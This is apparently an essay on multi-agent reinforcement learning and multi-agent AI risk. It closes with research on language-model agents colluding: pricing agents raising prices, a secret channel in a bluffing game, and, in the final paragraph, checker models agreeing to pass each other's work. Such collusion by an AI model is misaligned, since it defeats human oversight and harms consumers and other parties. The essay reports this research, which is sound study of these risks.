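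When Son and colleagues trained VDN on random play for 20,000 steps, it learned values in the same order: about $-5.4$ for (A, A), between $-3.9$ and $-4.7$ for cells with one A, and between $-3.0$ and $-3.6$ for the rest. Its agents therefore avoided A and got 0. QMIX also failed, learning about $-8$ for all five cells containing an A, which is the average of their payoffs, and about 0 for the other four. The monotonic constraint, which Son and colleagues blame, is not enough to explain this result, because QMIX could have represented a better fit that selects the right action. A monotonic table with 8 for (A, A) and $-6$ everywhere else has a total squared error of 288, against 320 for the table QMIX approached.

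QTRAN, their own method, learns an unconstrained joint Q-function alongside the local ones. If the agents can see the whole state, the local values must add up to the joint value at the agents' preferred actions, and to at least the joint value for all other actions. The sum can therefore be far too high for poor actions without changing which actions the agents choose. In the matrix game, the sum was 8.00 for (A, A) and 6.13 for (A, B), whose true value is $-12$, and the agents chose correctly. QTRAN was less reliable in a harder test, in which four predators lost reward whenever one of them caught prey alone. At the highest penalty, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey, and the basic version of QTRAN never reached a positive reward.

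Yang and Wang object that the approximation error of these methods is almost impossible to analyse and that the imposed structure hinders exploration. They recommend Yang's own alternative, Q-DPP, which encourages agents to behave differently from one another.

### Adding one policy at a time

Factorisation requires a common reward. For competing agents, the survey describes policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and co-authors introduced in 2017. PSRO replaces a huge game with a small table. Each row and column is a whole policy, such as a trained neural network, and each entry is the average result of simulated matches. PSRO solves the table for an equilibrium, trains a new policy against that equilibrium by ordinary reinforcement learning, adds the policy to the table, and repeats. Because the opponent is fixed during each round of training, the learner faces a stationary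 environment.

Suppose the table for rock-paper-scissors starts with only rock. The best response is paper, and once paper is added, the equilibrium is to always play paper. The best response to that is scissors. With all three policies in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy does better against that mix, so the process stops.

The example also shows that Yang and Wang are wrong to say that an $\epsilon$-equilibrium of the small game is a $2\epsilon$-equilibrium of the underlying one. In the first round, rock is an exact equilibrium of the small game, but paper beats it every time in the underlying game. An equilibrium of the small game only rules out gains from switching to policies included in that game.

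Yang and Wang limit PSRO to zero-sum games, mainly between two players, when Nash equilibrium is used to solve the table. For several players with arbitrary rewards, they suggest replacing Nash equilibrium with α-Rank, which uses a graph with a node for every combination of policies and an arrow wherever one player gains by switching. (The survey's definition has the arrows the wrong way round.) A random walk follows the arrows, with occasional mistakes, and α-Rank scores each combination by how much time the walk spends there. At the junction, the arrows lead away from the combinations where both cars yield or both rush, so the walk splits nearly all its time equally between the two combinations where one car rushes and the other yields.

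Unlike Nash equilibrium, this distribution is unique and can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the graph. But ten players with five policies each give a graph of 9,765,625 nodes, so the combinatorial problem remains. The drivers also can't use the distribution to decide which of them should yield. α-Rank requires a different way of choosing new policies, because ordinary best responses can miss the combinations where the walk ends up.

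### Responding to the average

Mean-field methods take on large numbers directly. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced an agent's interactions with each of its neighbours by its interaction with their average. Both authors of the survey worked on this paper. The derivation begins by assuming that only pairs of agents interact:

$$Q^i(s,\mathbf a)=\frac{1}{N^i}\sum_k Q^i(s,a^i,a^k),$$

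where $k$ runs over agent $i$'s $N^i$ neighbours. Each action is a vector with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the neighbours' mean action $\bar a^i$ lists the fraction of them taking each option. Writing $a^k=\bar a^i+\delta^{i,k}$ and expanding around the mean gives

$$Q^i(s,\mathbf a)=Q^i(s,a^i,\bar a^i)+\nabla_{\bar a^i} Q^i(s,a^i,\bar a^i)\cdot\frac{1}{N^i}\sum_k\delta^{i,k}+\frac{1}{2N^i}\sum_k\rho^{i,k}.$$

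The first-order term is zero because deviations from a mean cancel. Yang and colleagues drop the last term, the second-order remainder, in which $\rho^{i,k}$ depends on the curvature of the Q-function. This leaves $Q^i(s,a^i,\bar a^i)$, which an agent can learn by a Q-learning update. The agents' actions and the mean action still depend on each other, so the algorithm computes the mean from the agents' previous behaviour and then lets each agent respond to it.

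For ten agents with five actions, there are 715 ways to divide the nine others among the actions. Each agent can take any of the five actions itself, so its table needs $5\times715=3{,}575$ entries per state instead of 9,765,625. A table for a hundred agents would still need about 22 million entries per state, but a neural network that takes as input the fraction of other agents choosing each action does not have to grow with the number of agents.

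The approximation requires neighbours to be interchangeable and no single one to matter much. A driver, for example, cannot learn from the average whether the car about to cross will stop. The pairwise assumption loses more than dropping the remainder does. With discrete actions, an average over pairs depends only on the fraction of neighbours taking each action, so a function linear in those fractions would reproduce it exactly. But the pairwise formula leaves out any effect that depends on a particular combination of neighbours. Later versions relax the similarity requirement by allowing several types of agent.

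The 2018 paper reports three experiments. In the first, Gaussian Squeeze, each of 100, 500 or 1,000 agents picks a number from 0 to 9, and together they try to maximise $x\,e^{-(x-400)^2/200^2}$, where $x$ is the total. With 100 agents, the two mean-field methods and four baselines all did well. With 500 and 1,000, only the mean-field methods learned. But the best total is about 445, and 100 agents choosing at random average 450, so the smallest version barely tests learning. A thousand random agents average 4,500, where the reward is practically zero, so the larger versions changed the starting point as well as the number of learners.

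The second experiment used the Ising model from physics, in which 400 magnetic spins on a 20-by-20 grid earn rewards for pointing the same way as their neighbours. Mean-field Q-learning closely matched a standard simulation, including the temperature of about 1.2 at which this alignment breaks down. In both this model and Gaussian Squeeze, other agents affect an agent's reward only through the sum of their actions, so averaging those actions loses no information about the reward.

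The third is a better test of the approximation. Two armies of 64 agents fought on a grid. The agents trained in self-play for 2,000 rounds, and then armies using different methods fought each other for 2,000 more. Mean-field Q-learning beat independent Q-learning, and mean-field actor-critic, which learns a policy and a value function together, beat ordinary actor-critic. But independent Q-learning did far better than mean-field actor-critic, so the choice of learning algorithm could matter more than whether an agent took account of its neighbours.

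### The strength of simple baselines

In the same month as the survey, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) reported in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that separate learners could match or beat the leading joint methods on a set of StarCraft battles. The learners used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which shifts a policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. PPO estimates the value of situations instead of joint actions, so it does not need the table of nearly ten million entries.

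Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, extended the comparison to four benchmarks and tuned QMIX as thoroughly as PPO. They also tested multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), whose value function receives extra information about the whole game during training. On most of the 23 StarCraft maps, both forms of PPO did at least as well as QMIX. On the map with 27 soldiers against 30, the median win rate was 39% for QMIX, 70% for independent PPO and 94% for MAPPO. In one football exercise, MAPPO scored in 88% of attempts and QMIX in 8%.

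Results from the cooperative card game Hanabi suggest that independent learning hurts performance when there are more players. With two players, independent PPO averaged 24.0 points and MAPPO 23.9. With five, independent PPO averaged 20.8 and MAPPO 23.0, and independent PPO also fell behind VDN.

Later test results are mostly consistent with this. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports that QMIX and its successor QPLEX tend to learn worse policies as the number of agents rises, though QPLEX and MAPPO were still among the most consistent methods overall. In *VolleyBots* (2025), a set of volleyball tasks for drones, MAPPO completed all three cooperative exercises and QMIX failed.

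These results weaken the case for using factorisation by default in team games, but they do not solve the coordination problem that motivates it. In the matrix game above, A is the better choice only if the partner chooses it with probability greater than 3/8. Independent learners that start at random choose it with probability 1/3, so PPO also begins by moving away from A. The benchmarks presumably contain few such traps, or only ones that ordinary exploration can escape.

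Simpler methods have also competed well with PSRO in two-player zero-sum games. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared PSRO and several other game-theoretic methods with PPO and its relatives, using 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information. They measured how much a perfect opponent could win from each trained policy, and the game-theoretic methods did not outperform the simpler ones. They suspect that earlier studies had tuned PPO badly, particularly by giving it too little incentive to randomise. PSRO also has the weakness of needing a lot of computation, since every new row of the table requires solving a whole reinforcement-learning problem.

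Researchers continue to improve both approaches. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a policy-gradient method whose policies lost over 15% less to a perfect opponent than those trained with independent PPO or MAPPO. The method used about 5% more computation. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025), Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman applied a version of PSRO to bargaining and other games. It approached equilibrium faster when they trained new policies against a stricter kind of equilibrium that also rules out irrational play later in the game.

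### Teams of language models

Much recent work on joint training involves language-model agents that divide a task. Wang co-authored one such paper, *MARFT* (2025), on multi-agent fine-tuning, which *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) cites. This work usually models collaboration as a team game from the survey, in which each agent sees only part of the state. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026), for example, an agent's observations are prompts, and it acts on its own record of the conversation, up to a fixed length.

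The survey's assumption of small action sets no longer holds. *FlexMARL* (2026) points out that, unlike in earlier MARL, an action in this work is a sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ replies of 100 tokens. An agent cannot list them all to find the one with the highest Q-value, as VDN and QMIX require, or count how many neighbours chose each.

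Policy-gradient methods need only samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as rapidly becoming the standard for training such agents. The model attempts a task several times, and GRPO scores each attempt by

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_j$ is the reward for attempt $j$. If two attempts out of four succeed with reward 1 and two fail with reward 0, the scores are 1 and −1. Training makes the successful attempts more likely, without a separate network to estimate values.

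A stochastic game also assumes a given reward function, which is realistic when a program can check the answer. *Mixture-of-Minds* (2025) trains a planner, a coder and an answerer to answer questions about tables. Exactly matching the correct answer makes up 90% of the answerer's reward, and using the right format makes up the other 10%. For open-ended work, designers may have to use a learned reward model, which can be wrong. Even a correct team reward doesn't show which agent earned it. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) lists this credit-assignment problem and non-stationarity among the persistent difficulties.

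*Mixture-of-Minds* avoids non-stationarity by training one agent at a time. The planner learns first, then the coder learns using the trained planner's plans, and finally the answerer learns with both in place. As in PSRO, each learner faces fixed partners, but here the planner gets no further training after the coder improves. Other projects train the agents together, and *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that these projects have rarely addressed GRPO's instability during joint training. Agents may also duplicate each other's work. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) describes a debate system that counters this by learning distinct roles along with the task.

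A fixed set of agents is still a reasonable assumption for a planner, a coder and an answerer, but not for what *SwarmBench* (2026) calls an agent swarm, in which an orchestrator creates sub-agents during the task and chooses their roles, models and tools. In a swarm, the number of agents $N$ in the survey's definition of a stochastic game is not fixed in advance, because one of the orchestrator's actions is to create another agent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the only industrial system in its review whose developer openly reports training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Moonshot reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

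## Safety in the survey and in later work on multi-agent AI risk

Yang and Wang give safety and robustness a single paragraph, in their closing list of research directions. They call an algorithm robust if it keeps performing well in settings that differ from its training environment. They call it safe if it acts only within limits fixed in advance and breaks them as rarely as possible, even while it is still learning. This definition is not quite consistent, since an algorithm that never breaks the limits has no violations to minimise. Their one example is autonomous driving. They write that theorists had only begun to deal with either problem for single agents. Having several agents makes both harder, they argue, because each agent's behaviour affects the others, especially when their interests conflict. Uncertainty about the environment adds to the difficulty, because a change in the environment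 also changes how opponents behave.

The 2020 text does not discuss catastrophic risk, misaligned goals or governance. In the revised edition, Yang and colleagues reprint the paragraph almost unchanged, and safety still has no chapter or section. The new introduction does mention using MARL to set a red team of language models against a blue team to find security problems, and to align language models with human preferences. The new passage on foundation models is about solving tasks faster and generalising better.

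### Rewards with a limit on cost

Wang and Yang soon worked on the problem themselves, as members of a larger group. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, cite the survey, though for its coverage of cooperative methods and not for its paragraph on safety. They start from a stochastic game in which all agents share one reward, and give each agent a cost function $C^i$ and a limit $c^i$. (An agent may have several of each.) The task is to find the joint policy that solves

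$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tR(s_t,\mathbf a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tC^i(s_t,a^i_t)\Big]\le c^i\ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

This is weaker than staying inside a safety zone, because the limit applies to an average. If a collision costs 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy can cause an immediate collision in one run out of a hundred and still meet the limit. Discounting weakens the limit further. With $\gamma=0.9$, a collision certain to happen at step 100 adds only about 0.00003 to the expected cost. The constraint rules out all violations only if costs are never negative and the limit is zero.

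In Gu and colleagues' formulation, an agent's immediate cost depends on the state and its own action, but other agents can raise its later costs by changing which states come next. They illustrate the danger with two cars that cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. A crash depends on both cars' actions, so it cannot be an immediate cost, and a designer would have to assign its cost to the state that follows.

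Their algorithm, MACPO, updates the agents one at a time, in random order. The team game from the previous section, which pays 2 if the agents choose different sides and 0 otherwise, shows why updating in turn helps. Suppose both agents currently choose left. Each would gain 2 by switching alone, but if both switch at once they get 0 again. If agent one switches first, agent two can take the new policy into account and stay where it is, so the team gets 2. In general, the gain from a joint change is the sum of the agents' successive gains, each calculated with the earlier agents' new choices in place. An agent that cannot find an improvement can keep its old policy, so the total never has to fall.

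Costs need a further argument, because every agent's change affects which states the others visit. Writing $J_C^i$ for agent $i$'s expected discounted cost and $\bar\pi$ for the new policies, Gu and colleagues prove that

$$J_C^i(\bar\pi)\ \le\ J_C^i(\pi)+L^i(\bar\pi^i)+\nu^i\sum_h D(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h),\qquad \nu^i=\frac{4\gamma\max|A_C^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $L^i$ estimates the change in cost from agent $i$'s new policy, assuming the agents keep visiting the same states. The last term accounts for the error in that estimate, and grows with $D$, the largest distance in any state between an agent's old and new policies, and with $A_C^i$, the amount by which an action costs more or less than the policy's average. Each agent may choose only policies that keep the right-hand side within its limit, minus the part of that limit earlier agents have already used. Each agent must also keep its policy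 change small enough that the others stay within their limits.

If the calculations are exact and the starting policy is safe, the theorem guarantees that the shared reward never falls from one round to the next and that every agent stays within its limit throughout training. But the pseudocode also allows an unsafe starting policy, in which case the guarantee about limits is false from the start.

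Exact calculations would also make learning very slow. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\nu^i$ is 39,600 times the largest value of $|A_C^i|$, so the policies could barely change at each update. The practical version replaces the largest distance with an average over sampled states and uses linear approximations of rewards and costs. Because of these approximations, it can produce a policy that breaks a limit. The agent then takes a step that reduces cost and ignores reward. A simpler alternative, MAPPO-Lagrangian, subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight while the cost is too high.

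Gu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots, with different agents controlling different parts of the body. They used five random seeds and started from unsafe policies. Both methods learned to reduce the safety cost to zero on the ant and cheetah robots, and almost to zero on a task in which two arms fit a peg into a hole. Independent PPO, MAPPO and HAPPO (an unconstrained method that also updates agents in sequence) largely violated the limits. Neither safe method earned more reward than HAPPO on any task, although MAPPO-Lagrangian beat ordinary MAPPO on the ant tasks. These are good results for a robot with one designer, but they do not address conflicting interests, which Yang and Wang had singled out as a particular difficulty.

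*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes a first step in that direction, with two players who have opposed rewards and joint constraints, so whether one player's policy is permissible depends on what the other does. The analysis assumes that neither player's actions affect the other's state, which is false when, for example, two cars collide.

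Yang's group at Peking University also applied the constrained formulation to language models. Its Safe RLHF method (2023) uses human judgements to learn a reward for helpfulness and a separate cost for harmfulness, and trains the model to maximise the reward while keeping the cost within a limit. This problem has only one learner, so it does not include the coupling between agents.

### Three ways for a group to fail

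Most research on the risks of interacting AI systems has come from elsewhere. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three failure modes. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is the same failure among agents whose goals differ but overlap, and collusion is cooperation that other people do not want. The report also lists seven risk factors. A reader of the survey would be familiar with some of them, such as unstable dynamics among agents that adapt to one another, but not with others, such as security attacks and goals that emerge only at the level of the group.

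Hammond and colleagues do not cite the survey, but they cite some of the same older work, including Zinkevich's paper on cyclic equilibria. They also classify games the same way, by how the agents' rewards are related. The survey's concepts therefore fit their taxonomy well, but there is no evidence that the survey influenced it.

Miscoordination corresponds to team games. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving conventions. One learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. A vision model described each scene, and the two models chose their actions. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40. In game-theoretic terms, "both right" and "both left" are equilibria, and each model had learned a different one. The result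 is hardly surprising, since the experimenters trained the models on conflicting conventions, but real fleets of cars from different countries could have the same problem.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other's behavior. They make no such prediction for conflict or collusion, where more capable agents may pursue their own interests more effectively and make the outcome worse.

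### An equilibrium that is worse for everyone

Conflict belongs to general-sum games. Hammond and colleagues define it as any outcome that is not Pareto optimal, meaning that at least one agent could do better without another doing worse. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example:

| | Agent two cooperates | Agent two defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent one cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent one defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

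An agent gets a higher reward by defecting whatever the other agent does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and each agent gets 1 when both would get 3 if they cooperated. A better learning algorithm does not help, because a method that passes the survey's usual test, convergence to equilibrium, will reliably reach the outcome with the lowest total reward.

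The example also contradicts a footnote in the survey's chapter on very large populations: "The Pareto optimum is a subset of NE", where NE stands for Nash equilibrium. Three of the four outcomes in the table are Pareto optimal, and none of them is an equilibrium. The equilibrium is the only outcome that is not Pareto optimal. (The definition of conflict has an odd consequence too. If one agent defects and the other cooperates, the outcome is Pareto optimal and so does not count as conflict, although the cooperator gets nothing.)

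The footnote is correct when all agents share one reward. If a joint policy already maximises that reward, no agent can gain by changing its own part. Yang and Wang were writing about a central controller that maximises the average reward of a large population, so they may have had this case in mind. But the claim holds there only if each agent is also trying to maximise the average. Suppose everyone in a large population plays the dilemma against random opponents, and a fraction $x$ cooperates. Cooperators get $3x$ and defectors get $1+4x$, so the average is

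$$x\cdot3x+(1-x)(1+4x)=1+3x-x^2.$$

This is highest at $x=1$, so the controller would have everyone cooperate, and each agent would get 3. An agent pursuing its own reward would then defect and get 5.

Repetition can make cooperation stable. Suppose both agents cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. Continuing to cooperate is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$, and defecting now is worth $5+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so cooperation is an equilibrium if $\gamma\ge1/2$. This requires the agents to remember the past, but the survey's equilibrium for stochastic games allows policies to depend only on the current state, and the repeated dilemma has only one state. Under that definition, constant defection is again the only equilibrium, unless the designer includes the previous moves in the state.

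In the revised edition, Yang and colleagues briefly mention another solution, program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read each other's source code. If both players submit the same program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, they get 3 each. A player who submits anything different against it gets at most 1. Program equilibrium is more practical for software than for people. Hammond and colleagues discuss a looser version, in which two agents built on the same model cooperate because each expects the other to reason as it does.

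Language-model agents have often failed at this kind of cooperation. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which Piatti and co-authors tested 15 models on fishing a shared lake, grazing a common pasture and limiting industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of cases. When one agent started taking too much, others often took more as well. Those models are more than two years old, so the percentage is a poor guide to current agents, but agents that share a resource still have the same incentive to overuse it.

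### Cooperation that harms others

The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma could also describe two shops, with a high price as cooperation and a low price as defection. The shops would see low prices as a failure to cooperate, while their customers would see high prices as collusion. The payoff table is the same in both cases, so whether the problem is conflict or collusion depends on the interests of people the table leaves out.

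Collusion is hard to match to one type of game. Hammond and colleagues associate it with competitive settings, but two agents with exactly opposed rewards have nothing to gain by colluding, since one's gain is the other's loss. Usually the colluders have partly shared interests and harm someone else, so the game between them is general-sum even if the game as a whole is zero-sum. Agents with a common goal can also collude by cooperating in ways their designers do not want. *Colosseum* (2026), which cites Hammond and colleagues, audits cooperative systems for collusion.

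Adaptive pricing algorithms became widespread at German petrol stations in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that they raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Fish and co-authors, in which language models acting as pricing agents soon charged more than competitive prices without communicating or being told to coordinate. The agents' written plans mentioned concern about price wars, the same threat that sustains cooperation in the repeated dilemma. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also describes a study in which an enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, but a prohibition in the prompt alone did not.

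*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) studies a more explicit kind of collusion. Agents played the bluffing game Liar's Bar, and two of them had adopted a secret communication channel. Over 31 games the two exchanged 1,869 messages, about 60 per game, ranging from 13 to 128. The researchers searched the messages for wording typical of six kinds of collusive content and found all six in every game. The agents wrote of "unbreakable" bonds and discussed how to target players outside the alliance. Because these agents had already adopted the channel, the counts don't measure how often agents would choose to collude, nor do they measure how much the messages helped them win.

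### When the rewards are unknown

Game theory is most useful for failures that can occur even when every agent does exactly what its owner wants. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents could serve their owners faithfully and still leave each owner with a payoff of 1 instead of 3. Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that aligning each agent separately, so that it pursues the intended goals, would not prevent conflict between owners with different interests.

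The theory also helps in choosing a remedy. A shared convention would solve the emergency-vehicle problem, but it would give neither prisoner a reason to cooperate, and better communication could make collusion easier. Some of the theory's predictions are easy to test. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 would make it an equilibrium, and an experimenter could check whether agents then cooperate more.

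All this work takes the agents' rewards as given. MACPO, for example, can avoid only the hazards for which a designer has written a cost function. Much of the concern about advanced AI is that an agent may pick up goals in training that its designers neither specified nor know about. Hammond and colleagues leave that problem out of their report because it can arise with a single agent. They also call the idea of agents "selecting" among equilibria contentious, and supplement game theory with work on complex systems and security.

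Unknown goals can also undermine the multi-agent analysis. Suppose training has left both agents in the dilemma wanting only to finish ahead of the other. Each then values an outcome by its own payoff minus the other's, which is 0 if they act alike, 5 for a lone defector and −5 for a lone cooperator. Defecting is still best whatever the other does, so the agents act the same way in a single round as before. But the game is now zero-sum, and because mutual cooperation is worth no more than mutual defection, the threat of future retaliation cannot sustain it. A designer who expected repetition to produce cooperation would be wrong, and could not discover the mistake by watching one round.

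Game theorists can allow for uncertainty about rewards by listing the types of agent that a player might face and giving each a probability. This works if the true type is on the list. It is not clear that a fixed reward function describes a language model's behaviour at all. In the experiment by Fish and co-authors, seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording affected how much the agents colluded.

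*Sticky Collusion* (2026) presents a related difficulty in experiments with GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Two agents exchange messages and then give verdicts on each other's work, which they are required to base on the complete log. Some pairs agree to accept each other's work instead. Many proposals for safe AI depend on one model checking another, so such agreements would matter in practice. *Sticky Collusion* reports that collusion can persist after the experimenters remove the incentive for it or replace the partner. An equilibrium analysis of the new game would not predict this, because that game no longer includes the old incentive or the old partner.
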